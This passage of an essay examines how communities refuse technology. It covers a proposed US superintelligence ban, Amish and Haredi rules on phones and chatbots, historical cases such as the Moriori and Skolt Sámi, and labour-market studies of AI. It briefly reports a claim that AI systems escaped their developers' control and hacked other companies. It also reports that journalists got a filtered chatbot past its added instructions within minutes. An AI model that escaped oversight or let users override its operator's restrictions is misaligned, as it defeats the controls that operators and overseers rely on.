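The bill has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill had when Sanders announced it. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the session that starts in January 2027, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Casar has also suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

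Superintelligence would be much harder to refuse than a reactor because, if it worked as its builders hope, it would give an enormous advantage to the rivals of any country that refused it. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) makes this objection and predicts that America would become a backward society while the rest of the world raced ahead. The United States would then be in roughly the same position as Japan in 1853, when it faced better-armed American warships.

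But the objection assumes that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. Sanders and Casar think nobody could. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their AI systems escaped control and hacked into other companies. If a superintelligence would be as dangerous to its builders as to everyone else, building one first brings no advantage, and a government has a selfish reason to refuse, as the shoguns did. The ban's prospects abroad therefore depend heavily on whether rival governments believe a superintelligence can be controlled. They could also believe a superintelligence is dangerous and build one anyway, for fear that someone else will.

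Imports would help Americans less than they helped Italians. The bill forbids deployment as well as development, so Americans could not rent a foreign superintelligence the way Italians bought French electricity. They might still buy medicines that one had designed, which would make the ban easier to bear, but they would then be relying on a machine that their own law bans as too dangerous.

A country could detect some violations about as readily as it could find reactors, because the largest AI systems are trained in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Other violations would be harder to detect, because a trained model is a file that people can copy, and better methods may reduce the computing power needed to make the next one. A separate bill, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress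 passes safety laws.

A ban on software is hard to word. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) examines the full text of the superintelligence bill, which also outlaws any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research, so Reason concludes that the bill would already make leading AI systems illegal. The EU had a similar problem with gene-edited plants, but there the boundary became too hard to detect, whereas existing AI may already exceed the bill's limit.

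Communities have refused data centres more often than countries have refused AI. Sanders says that voters in 46 of 47 communities chose to halt or limit new data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. People there can still use chatbots that run on machines elsewhere, much as Austrians can use power from Czech reactors. The votes are therefore stronger evidence of what people want built near them than of whether they would give up AI.

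Companies can hold back as well. International Business Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* reports that Amodei has announced a delay in training Anthropic's next leading model while the company strengthens its safety measures. A company that waits alone faces the same competitive pressure as a country that does, and its competitors are closer.

A ban on superintelligence would also have to last longer, and with fewer lapses, than any refusal in the table. With a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years. Italy can close a reactor it regrets building, but people might not be able to reverse a decision to build a superintelligence. A ban in one country would also do little to protect its farming villages if another country built one.

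## How Amish and Haredi communities choose their technology, including AI

A church or a Hasidic dynasty, unlike a government, makes rules only for its own members, and adults who dislike the rules can leave, though they often lose family and friends. It also has no border to close, so its members have to keep refusing things on sale in the next street. In this they resemble the imagined settlement without smartphones much more than any government does.

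The Amish are traditionalist Christians of Swiss and Alsatian origin who live mostly in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana. The Haredim are strictly observant Orthodox Jews, often called ultra-Orthodox. They include the Hasidic dynasties, each led by a rebbe, and other communities centred on yeshivas, or religious academies. The Times of Israel's *After years studying Haredi Jews, Israeli researcher feels at home* describes the work of Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar, who has compared the two groups. The Amish don't drive cars or keep phones in their homes, though some have landlines in their workshops. Haredim in Israel drive and use electricity, and a growing number own smartphones with filters that block content they consider improper. Roughly, the Amish restrict machines, while the Haredim restrict content. A chatbot causes trouble for both methods because it can reach people through an ordinary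 phone line and talk about anything.

### How an Amish district decides

Each Amish church decides for itself which technology to allow, and the United States has about 2,600 of these churches, according to New York Magazine's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). Wikipedia's *Amish* puts the population at 411,060 in 2025. That is roughly 160 people per church, including children, which is few enough that everyone soon knows who has bought what.

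The Amish call a church district's rules its Ordnung, and most of them are unwritten. Twice a year, before communion, the baptised members go over the rules together, and a serious disagreement can delay communion. Often somebody has already started using a new device by then. The neighbours and ministers watch what happens to his family and his business, and the church later accepts the device, forbids it or attaches conditions. Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned the telephone from homes around 1910, and over the following decades their successors came to tolerate shared telephones in small sheds outside.

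One common rule lets members use a technology but not own it. *Lessons of Amish Hackers* (Kelly, 2010) describes a constant stream of minivans carrying Amish men in a community that won't own cars. Hiring a ride takes money and planning, so a man is less likely to spend his evenings in the city. The Amish depend on cars for much of their work, so this is selective adoption rather than refusal.

Amish churches make such different choices that counting the Amish as a single group of adopters or refusers would be misleading. Daniel Wengerd, a minister in Holmes County, Ohio, belongs to an Old Order church that forbids smartphones and social media but allows e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and internet access through a religious filter. Some of the strictest Amish groups do without indoor plumbing.

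Lindsay Ems reports in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that Amish bishops and ministers gradually move opinion in one direction through many public and private conversations. She began three years of fieldwork in Amish communities in 2012, as a doctoral researcher in media studies, and interviewed about 30 of their thought leaders. The bishops and ministers teach what counts as proper use, rely on how the church handled earlier devices, and present restraint as part of being Amish. A businessman told her that adolescents in particular need to learn the reasons for the rules.

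Many members don't follow the rules strictly. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a cell phone even though their church forbade it. Noah, a 57-year-old minister and entrepreneur, had a smartphone and a Facebook account, and he thought that how people use a technology matters more than whether they use it. Ems sees this as freedom to adapt, which members work out in long conversations with their families and churches.

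It could also be the start of a rule's collapse. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* mentions an Amish man who regularly texts a distant friend, wishes he did it less, and thinks it will be "the end of Amish life". We can't tell from Ems's interviews which reading is right. Thought leaders have some reason to describe the system as healthy, especially those who bend the rules themselves. To find out, somebody would have to follow young phone owners for 20 years and see what they teach their own children.

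Men with businesses may also do most of the rule-bending. Neriya-Ben Shahar surveyed 40 Old Order women in Lancaster County, and Anabaptist Historians' *Digital Mennonites* reports that none had a smartphone and only 8%, about three women, had ever browsed the internet.

### Devices that leave something out

When a church wants only some features of a technology, its members sometimes build a version without the others. In one settlement Ems visited, about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed a way to make calls. Many people had already bought cell phones, and several ministers wanted them to stop. The ministers feared that private texting would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would bring pornography into the community.

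The settlement's answer was the black-box phone, a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter and can't send texts or open web pages. The whole crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. The prototype Ems saw was in a plywood box. The makers kept the phone bulky on purpose so that people would be more likely to leave it in the van.

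The plain computer follows the same idea. Allen Hoover, a Mennonite from a group that also drives horses and buggies, released the first one, the Classic Word Processor, in about 2005. It handles documents, spreadsheets and invoices but has no modem, internet connection, sound, photographs or games. Hoover told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it runs on Linux, a free operating system, because the makers wanted to avoid Windows and Mac. He guesses they sell 400 a year. At a business fair in Lancaster County, people queued to see it, but some plain communities banned it as too similar to an ordinary computer.

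Daniel, a furniture maker in Ems's study, used neither email nor the internet, but his customers, mostly not Amish, had moved their ordering online. He now uses PcFreeMail, a service that turns emails into faxes and faxes into emails, and prints his orders in the office. This is slower than using ordinary software, but he considers the delay worth it.

All three designs work because they can provide the useful function without the harmful one. A builder can make a call without being able to text, and can prepare an invoice without web access. The designs also rely on outsiders to run the cellular network, make the computer chips and keep the email service going, so a settlement without those suppliers would lose these compromises.

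### Chatbots in Holmes County

Holmes County has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. Erik German, who reported from there for New York Magazine, found one extended family using AI without much hesitation. The men mostly used it to improve emails to clients, review contracts, make spreadsheets and track production. Daniel Wengerd, the minister, had also used ChatGPT to help write his wife a Valentine's note, and she noticed at once that it didn't sound like him.

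Ian Wengerd, a cousin, owns a metal-fabrication firm with about 30 staff that does some work for state and federal agencies. He told the magazine that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. This is good evidence that his firm needs computers but weaker evidence that it needs AI, since it presumably managed without chatbots before they came out.

Nobody German interviewed used a smartphone, according to Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. They use the internet through Christian filtering services, almost entirely at work. For John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens, the rule about where the computer stays matters more than any rule about AI. He said he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because at home he is riding a horse or feeding the birds.

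His brother Lewis got around that arrangement, apparently without meaning to. Lewis's employer, a concrete contractor, had asked him to research an excavating machine. He had no computer nearby and his church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone and asked ChatGPT. The church's rule applied to a type of device, and OpenAI had made its service available on other phones. The Amish had decades to watch the telephone before they settled their rules, but AI products change several times between one communion and the next.

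Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online, and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. Together, these estimates put the share who have tried it under 5%, while Microsoft estimates that 31% of working-age Americans use AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* applies Yoder's figures to a settlement of about 40,000 people and estimates a couple of thousand users at most.

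Even Yoder's estimate may be too high. It was not based on a survey, and a large part of any Amish settlement is too young for work that needs a spreadsheet. It could also be too low because, according to Amish America, some teenagers have easier access to smartphones than their parents do. Most of the people quoted in an article about the Amish falling in love with AI share a surname, so they may not be representative of the Amish.

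### Filters, kosher phones and the rulings on AI

Haredi leaders had a similar argument about the internet. In 2012 about 40,000 men filled the New York Mets' stadium to hear rabbis condemn it. Louis Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* quotes the anthropologist Ayala Fader, who says that the leaders first wanted a total ban and quickly realised it was impossible. They settled for filters, which technicians now install on members' computers and phones. Many people carry a "kosher phone", which either filters the web or has no browser. Many Haredi schools enforce the system by turning away children whose parents don't comply.

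A phone without a browser can still call or text an AI. Lewis Wengerd used such a service in Ohio. In Israel a rabbis' committee can block telephone numbers, but the United States has no equivalent, according to Israel National News. Rabbis in Lakewood, New Jersey, were alarmed to learn that people were reaching chatbots by call or text. On 4 January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met there to plan a communal fast and discuss whether to ban AI texting or promote phones that block it.

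The rabbis objected to AI itself as well as to what it might show people. One of those present told Keene that people who get used to a machine that agrees with them won't cope with friction at home. The rabbis also regard the effort of studying the Torah as holy. A chatbot that produces a commentary for the Sabbath table removes that effort, so this objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate and modest AI.

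No central body governs Haredi Jews, so the Lakewood decisions bound nobody outside the groups that accepted them. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* adds that other Haredim mocked the attempt and argued that AI has kosher uses. Individual dynasties have made firmer rules, and their rules differ:

| Dynasty | What the leaders forbid or discourage | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
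| Skver, 2023 | All use of AI | Nothing |
| Karlin-Stolin, 2025 | Independent use by teenagers, casual use by adults | Brief use by adults for specific, necessary information |
| Gur, 2026 | Any dialogue with an AI, even for work | Supervised tools that only produce an output, such as a picture |
| Satmar, May 2026 | Phones with AI apps already installed | Phones without them |

In the Skver ruling, reported by The Forward, more than a dozen rabbis compared AI tools to an unfiltered internet. A committee on media issued the Karlin-Stolin rules, according to Israel National News. Satmar's rebbe issued his rules in an emergency broadcast and warned that even a kosher phone could connect a child to impurity in a moment.

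The Gur rabbis ban conversation with an AI but allow some other uses of AI at work. Israel National News stresses the ban, which applies even for professional purposes and extends to customer-service bots. NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report, *Раввины Гурского хасидизма запретили использовать искусственный интеллект*, stresses that the rabbis recognise the need for some AI at work. A Gur accountant may not ask a chatbot about a tax rule, but a Gur designer may use an approved image generator if the dynasty's technology centre supervises it and the program can't chat. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes the ruling in the same way.

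Other Haredi advisers set different limits. Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a guide for religious teachers, treats occasional office use for a defined purpose as use of a tool, so by its standard the Gur accountant would be doing nothing wrong. Its concern is chatbots on teenagers' phones.

### How far people obey

Reporting from inside these communities suggests that many members don't follow their leaders' rulings. David, a 32-year-old from a very conservative non-Hasidic community in Israel, told Spiriton that almost everyone there has internet access, usually filtered, and that everyone consults ChatGPT. Some of his friends have removed their stricter filters because the filters made AI useless for their jobs, so the attempt to control AI has weakened the older controls on the internet. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who vehemently opposes AI, said that his daughters use it regularly,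 two of them in graphic design and accounting.

Spiriton's news organisation, Shomrim, also tested a filter whose maker tries to control AI conversations by adding its own instructions to the model. On a computer in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city near Tel Aviv, Shomrim's reporters posed as a yeshiva student and questioned the model. Within a few minutes they had got past the instructions, and the model was discussing theologies without a Supreme Being and encouraging the "student" to join the army.

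A chatbot is harder to restrict than the builders' phone. A manufacturer can leave out texting, but a chatbot uses the same ability to answer whatever people type when it drafts a contract and when it advises a daughter on leaving home. Gur's rabbis banned conversation with AI altogether, giving up most of its usefulness. The Hasidic movement Chabad has tried something closer to the plain computer. According to NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ*, Chabad representatives asked the computer scientist Moshe Koppel to build a chatbot that answers from rabbinic literature. Koppel insists that it is for study and should not replace a rabbi. People who use it have adopted AI, but in a version made by people who draw on the same religious texts.

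AI also appears inside products that a community has already approved. In Williamsburg, a Hasidic neighbourhood of New York, a customer asked a technician to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp. The technician had spent ten years making devices kosher and had never received that request. The founder of his organisation, the Technology Awareness Group, admitted that the group can't yet control such features effectively.

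Ruth Tsuria, a researcher at Seton Hall University, conducted an informal poll in the United States in 2025. NEWSru.co.il reports that 94% of her ultra-Orthodox respondents used AI at least once a week, and two-thirds asked it about Jewish law. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that the bans had failed almost completely and that Haredim used AI far more than other Americans.

An informal poll can't show what share of a community uses AI, because people who don't use it have little reason to answer. If 60% of a community used AI every week, and users were ten times as likely as non-users to respond, 94% of the answers would come from users. An online poll would also miss everyone who stays offline. The Algemeiner's *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* (2021) reported that two-thirds of Israeli Haredim used the internet. If 94% of those internet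 users used AI, they would make up about 63% of the community.

Some errors could run the other way, since people who break a rabbi's rule may not admit it to a researcher. "Ultra-Orthodox" also includes many people whose leaders never banned AI. A respondent from Chabad who asks a chatbot about the Sabbath isn't disobeying anyone, and their answer isn't evidence of whether anyone in Skver obeys. Tsuria's poll makes it hard to believe that American Haredim have generally avoided AI, and this fits Spiriton's reporting from Israel. But the poll can't show how well any particular ban has worked.

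Parents have had more success keeping children offline, at least before chatbots. In the same Israeli survey, 88% of Haredi parents restricted their children's internet access. Only 13% of Haredi under-18s used the internet, compared with 75% of other Jewish Israelis that age.

### Growth, and the children who stay

Amish and Haredi communities have grown so far, although believers in universal adoption expect refusers to dwindle as their members leave. The Amish grew from about 178,000 people in 2000 to 411,060 in 2025, about 3.4% a year. Israel has about 1.4 million Haredim, whose numbers grow by about 4% a year. *Statistical Report on Ultra–Orthodox Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) describes a society that has grown rapidly for two decades and is changing quickly, pulled between joining the wider society and keeping apart from it.

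At these rates the Amish double about every 21 years and Israel's Haredim about every 18. If that continued for a century, there would be nearly 12 million Amish and about 70 million Haredim in Israel, seven times the country's present population. The Haredi figure is implausibly high, so their growth has to slow well before then.

Growth depends on how many children couples have and how many of those children stay. About 85% of people raised Amish join the church as adults. Estimates for Israeli Haredim are in the same region, though they vary according to whether somebody who moves to a milder form of Orthodoxy has left. Suppose each couple has six children and 85% of them stay and marry inside the community. Two parents then have 5.1 successors, and the population multiplies by 2.55 in a generation. With 28 years between generations it doubles in about 21 years, as the Amish have done.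 Smaller families or lower retention would slow this a good deal:

| Children per couple | Share who stay | Change per generation | Time to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 times | 21 years |
| 6 | 60% | 1.8 times | 33 years |
| 4 | 85% | 1.7 times | 37 years |
| 4 | 60% | 1.2 times | 106 years |
| 4 | 45% | 0.9 times | Shrinks |

A community with six children per couple can lose almost two-thirds of them and still not shrink, so a sudden disappearance is unlikely. But the same pressure could reduce both family size and the share of children who stay. Peaceful Societies (2017) describes young Amish people around Lancaster County who can't buy farms because there isn't enough land for such large families. Some move to emptier places, and others take jobs or open businesses in town, where they need the internet. Children are also less useful to a shopkeeper than to a farmer,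 so families may become smaller.

AI might make it easier to leave these communities. Malki, a 21-year-old who left an insular Hasidic community about a year before she spoke to Spiriton, had grown up believing that the outside world was monstrous, and she was afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave. She asked an AI about work, relationships and how to tell her parents. She already had internet access and was already thinking of leaving, so the idea didn't come from AI, but she says she can't imagine having left without AI. That matters for a community's retention, which depends partly on how many people think of leaving but never manage to.

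Retention figures also count everyone who stays in the church, whatever technology the church now allows. If every Amish district accepted chatbots tomorrow and 85% of the children still joined, the population would grow as before, even though the Amish no longer refused AI. The Old Order Amish are also the minority that remained after about two-thirds of the Amish took a more accommodating path in the second half of the nineteenth century. Most of the accommodating churches eventually merged with the Mennonites. Anyone who studies only today's Old Order Amish will therefore overestimate how often such communities resist change.

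The Amish have gone without owning cars for over a century, even though their neighbours drive, and their population is far larger than when cars arrived. This shows that a community can refuse a very useful technology for a long time. It doesn't show that a community could refuse AI for long, because the Amish can still hire a driver when they need a car, and using a driver doesn't mean letting him answer their children's questions, as an AI could.

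### Customers, hospitals and soldiers

Neither group is self-sufficient. Ian Wengerd's firm works for government agencies, the furniture maker's customers are mostly outsiders, and the 100 construction crews leave their settlement every morning to build for other people. Keene calls the internet the economic lifeblood of Haredi communities. Online selling suits them because women can work from home and men can trade without revealing who they are. In Israel, only a little over half of working-age Haredi men have jobs, and many families live on the wife's wages, donations and state benefits.

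This exposes the Haredim to AI sooner than the Amish. AI can already do accounting, graphic design and the work of running an online shop, so a Haredi woman who obeys a strict ban may have to compete with people who finish the same job in minutes. An Amish carpenter's prices depend much more on wood and labour, at least until robots improve. This may partly explain why AI seems to have spread widely among Haredim but little among the Amish, though the evidence on both is thin.

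Both also rely on medicine that their own schools don't prepare anyone to practise. Haredim make wide use of modern hospitals. Amish children usually leave school at about 14, so the community has to find its doctors elsewhere. In Lancaster County, the Clinic for Special Children has treated inherited diseases among Amish and Mennonite families since 1989, and it uses genetic testing. These parents may refuse a computer at home but accept a diagnosis that requires one. They could likewise accept a drug designed by an AI.

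Amish and Haredi communities rely on other people to defend them. The Amish are pacifists, but they make up only about one in 800 Americans, so their absence from the army makes no practical difference. Most Haredi men in Israel have also stayed out of the army, to study. But Haredim are about a seventh of Israel's population, and the country is often at war, so their exemption has become one of the most bitter disputes in Israeli politics.

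Growth therefore weakens the argument that a strong state can easily protect a small minority. Israel's statistics bureau has projected that Haredim will be about a third of the population by 2065. A state that can excuse one person in 800 from fighting or from using the tools of the modern economy can't easily excuse one in three. AI could make the exemption easier to sustain by reducing the need for soldiers and workers, or harder if the majority came to see it as a weakness that rivals could exploit. The Amish won't reach that share soon, since at their present growth rate they would need about 85 years to reach 2% of today's American population.

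These communities could lose their income much sooner. A black-box phone or a fax service helps an Amish business talk to customers who have changed their habits, but it can't win back customers who have found a much cheaper supplier.

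## How people are changed by technologies they did not adopt

Other people's technology can change a community in more ways than taking its customers. Some of the other changes have been violent, and some were so gradual that nobody decided on them. Researchers have begun to look for such effects from AI, but most have had to guess who the non-users were.

### Conquest on the Chatham Islands

The Moriori are a Polynesian people who had settled the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of mainland New Zealand, by about 1500. In the sixteenth century, after bloody fighting between their groups, a chief called Nunuku-whenua forbade killing, and the Moriori kept his law for roughly 300 years. Men could still settle quarrels by fighting with sticks, but had to stop as soon as one of them bled.

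On the mainland, Māori tribes began buying muskets from European traders in the early 1800s. The tribes that got them first raided their neighbours, who then bought muskets too, and between 20,000 and 40,000 people died in the wars that followed. Two tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, had left their homeland in Taranaki under pressure from better-armed enemies. In late 1835, about 900 of their people landed on the Chathams, having forced the crew of a European ship to take them there.

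The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, held a council. Some of the younger men wanted to fight, but the elders answered that Nunuku's law was a moral duty they couldn't drop when it became inconvenient. The council decided to offer the newcomers peace and a share of the islands. The invaders attacked before hearing the offer. They killed about 300 people, enslaved the rest and forbade them to marry one another. By the early 1860s only about 100 Moriori were alive.

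Dafoe's theory allows for both copying and conquest, and in New Zealand both happened within a generation. Muskets explain only part of what happened on the Chathams. The invaders also carried clubs and hatchets, and they might have won without guns against people who refused to kill. The Moriori had deliberately renounced war, but they had not rejected muskets the way an Amish church rejects smartphones, since they had had little chance to buy any. Muskets mattered more on the mainland, where the arms race had already pushed two tribes to look for new land.

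The case also suggests that a distant government may fail to protect the people under its rule. Britain annexed the Chathams in 1842, but the Moriori remained slaves until 1863, and in 1870 a land court awarded more than 97% of the land to their conquerors. Peoples who live in isolation today likewise depend on distant governments to keep outsiders away. The Moriori survived, and 1,806 people identified as Moriori in 2023, but most live outside the Chathams.

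### Snowmobiles among the Skolt Sámi

The Skolts are a group of Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia's Kola Peninsula. After the Soviet Union took the Skolts' old territory in the Second World War, one Skolt community moved to Sevettijärvi in northern Finland. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto did fieldwork there in 1958–59, when the herders still worked with skis, dogs and reindeer sleds. By the time he returned in 1967, snowmobiles had arrived, though nobody had imposed them, and he could compare the community before and after.

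The region's first snowmobile buyers were four herders just to the north, in Utsjoki, who bought their machines in late 1962 (Müller-Wille and Pelto, 1971, *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*). They were young, wealthy and influential in their herding association. At the end of the decade a snowmobile still cost $1,000 to $1,400, a heavy expense for most of their neighbours. The last man in Utsjoki to travel by reindeer sled, who was 70, held out until the winter of 1966–67 and then bought a snowmobile.

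A herder who preferred skis couldn't just carry on using them, because herding is shared work. Reindeer from many households graze together, and their owners have to round them up to mark the calves and choose animals for slaughter. In Utsjoki, eight to ten riders on snowmobiles could search about 2,000 square kilometres and go home every night, whereas men with sleds had stayed out for weeks. The engines frightened the reindeer, which also became wilder and harder to approach on skis as herders spent less time with them.

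Owners who lost track of their reindeer also lost calves, because a calf that nobody marked in its first year went to auction. In Sevettijärvi, a handful of younger men with snowmobiles bought many of these animals. A skier could therefore lose his herd partly because other people had snowmobiles, and staying on skis made this more likely. Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* describes enormous social pressure in the Utsjoki district to buy a snowmobile, while some poorer herders left the occupation because they couldn't afford one.

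Pelto found that a community where wealth had been fairly equal had become much less so. It had also come to depend on fuel, spare parts and cash from outside, a change he called "de-localisation". Everett Rogers, who retold the case in his textbook on the spread of innovations, reports that the average household's herd fell from 52 reindeer to 12 by 1971 and that about two-thirds of households gave up herding. The decline continued. *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi* (Itkonen, 2018) reports that every Skolt in Sevettijärvi lived partly from reindeer in 1951, but only a quarter did in 2002. Of the 41 households still herding, two had more than 400 reindeer and 18 had fewer than 80.

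Besides the snowmobile, overgrazing and a series of disastrous winters reduced the herds. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state began to subsidise only owners with at least 80 reindeer. Itkonen found that 85% of Sevettijärvi's herders objected to this policy, but it went ahead. The state thus added to an inequality that began when other people adopted the snowmobile.

Russia offers a rough comparison with the Nordic countries, where snowmobiles arrived about a decade earlier. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, found no similar upheaval among the Russian nomads he visited. Distances were longer, fuel and spare parts harder to get, and Soviet planners had invested in aircraft and large tracked vehicles. Stammler considers it an overstatement to blame mechanised transport alone for the changes in the Nordic countries. He expected mobile phones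 to change nomadic life more than snowmobiles had, but with less inequality, because phones need little maintenance.

Other researchers see more continuity. Helander-Renvall points out that riders still need the old knowledge of snow, weather and animals, and that some young men learned it because their snowmobiles took them to places where they could. In *Skolt Sami Reindeer Ownership*, Itkonen (2019) judges that Skolt herding had adjusted to industrial society fairly well, but that the concentration of ownership now endangers it. People who never rode a snowmobile also benefited. Kitti notes in *Reindeer herding of the Finnish Sámi* that hydatid disease, caused by a dog parasite, had been fairly common among herding families in the 1950s but disappeared after snowmobile riders replaced the herding dogs.

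### Cochlear implants and signing Deaf communities

A community can also shrink because the people who would have joined it no longer do. Many people who use a sign language call themselves Deaf, with a capital letter, and regard deafness as part of their culture rather than an illness. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most Deaf people learned to sign at school or from friends, and the community relies on hearing families for nearly all its new members.

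A cochlear implant turns sound into electronic signals for the hearing nerve. It doesn't give ordinary hearing, but many children who receive one early learn to speak well. Parents have to decide when the child is very young, and most hearing parents choose the implant. In Britain in 2011, 74% of the children who could benefit from an implant had received one by the age of three, and 94% by 17, but only about 5% of suitable adults had one. An adult who refuses an implant keeps her own way of life but has no say in whether other parents choose one for their babies.

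The linguist Trevor Johnston set off the main argument about where this would lead with *W(h)ither the deaf community?* (2004), which estimated that about 6,500 deaf people used Auslan, the Australian sign language, less than half of an earlier estimate. He drew on school enrolments, the national census and hearing tests of newborns, and found that severe childhood deafness was rarer than people had assumed. He blamed several causes besides implants, including better medical care, genetics and the teaching of deaf children in ordinary schools. A later study of Deaf Australians, *Going, going, but not gone*, sums up his warning as extinction within "half a lifetime".

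That warning is hard to accept literally. Suppose that 100 children join a community every year at the age of five and remain for 70 years, so that it has 7,000 members. If the number joining fell to 20 a year, the community would still have 4,200 members after 35 years. If nobody joined, it would have 3,500, though the youngest would be about 40. But with 20 joining a year, the number of signing pupils aged 5 to 17 would fall from 1,300 to 260 within 13 years, so the places where children learn to sign could disappear decades before the last signers died.

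The replies to Johnston mostly concerned the speed and consequences of the decline. Hyde (2006), in *Comments on 'W(h)ither the deaf community?'*, accepted that fewer children were being born deaf in Australia and that this would probably continue. He doubted that the decline would be as fast as Johnston feared or make a lively signing community impossible. Jones (2019), in *Where will deaf is me be*, describes similar worries in Britain, where a Deaf organisation had been concerned since 2005 that fewer deaf children were learning British Sign Language, and studied how speakers of endangered languages had revived their languages.

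The Australian census has since recorded a rise in the number of people who use Auslan at home, from 10,112 in 2016 to 16,242 in 2021. Part of the rise may come from a change in the census question, from what language people "speak" at home to what language they "use". The count also includes hearing relatives, so we can't tell from it whether deaf children are still joining. The half a lifetime in Johnston's prediction has nearly 20 years left. On present evidence, the language has more users than he expected, but the community may increasingly consist of people who can also hear or who joined as adults.

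Hearing people could keep sign language in use if they wanted to. *The moral case for sign language education* (Bowman-Smart, Gyngell and colleagues, 2019) proposes making it compulsory in ordinary schools, partly to ease the tensions that cochlear implants have caused. A child with an implant could then learn both sign and spoken language. But education ministries would have to decide to do this, and the Deaf community can only campaign for it.

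### Chatbot words in human speech

Researchers haven't had time to follow communities through decades of AI, as Pelto's successors did with the snowmobile, but they have found some early effects on speech. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024) transcribed about 280,000 talks from the YouTube channels of universities and other academic institutions, and tracked words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers used some of these words up to 51% more often than in the three years before.

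Some speakers may have read out text that ChatGPT wrote, so unscripted conversation makes a better test. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) examined 22 million words of such conversation from science and technology podcasts. Words associated with chatbots became moderately more common after 2022, while synonyms of those words showed no consistent change. This makes it less likely that people had simply come to prefer more formal language.

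Neither team knew which speakers used chatbots. An average rise of 50% could mean that everyone had picked up the words a little, or that a third of speakers used them two and a half times as often and the rest hadn't changed. The spread to non-users is therefore an inference. It is plausible, because people copy one another's words all the time, but confirming it would require recording known non-users over several years.

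The effect is also small for this question. An elder can start saying "delve" without losing authority or members. It would matter more if people picked up a chatbot's opinions in the same way, but word counts can't show whether they do.

### Jobs in exposed occupations

The best-known American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of workers up to mid-2025. It ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to replace people's work rather than help them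 with it.

A young programmer who refuses AI could be as likely to lose a job this way as one who uses it, perhaps more likely. But payroll records don't include who used a chatbot, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't tell the two apart. Some of the decline may have other causes, such as higher interest rates and overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including both users and non-users of chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than about 1%.

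Comparing users with non-users can miss a change that affects both, so this result may be less reassuring for people who refuse AI than it looks. Suppose that AI cuts the price of a translation by 10%. A translator who uses it and one who doesn't would both earn 10% less per page. If they translated the same number of pages, they would earn the same amount, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that AI had no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard reduced this problem by also comparing workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that didn't, but a price drop across the whole country would affect both groups.

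Falling demand is easier to see in freelance work, because clients can switch to a chatbot at once. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) studied freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for single tasks. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed occupations such as writing received about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than expected from the trend in other occupations. Highly rated freelancers did no better. The sample must have included both people who used AI and people who didn't, but again nobody recorded who used it.

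The freelancers are the closest current match for the settlement's furniture makers, who lose customers to the town's machines. The measured losses are far smaller than the imagined ones, but AI has improved a great deal since all three datasets ended, so the data are a poor guide to how large the losses could become.

### Applicants who would rather not deal with AI

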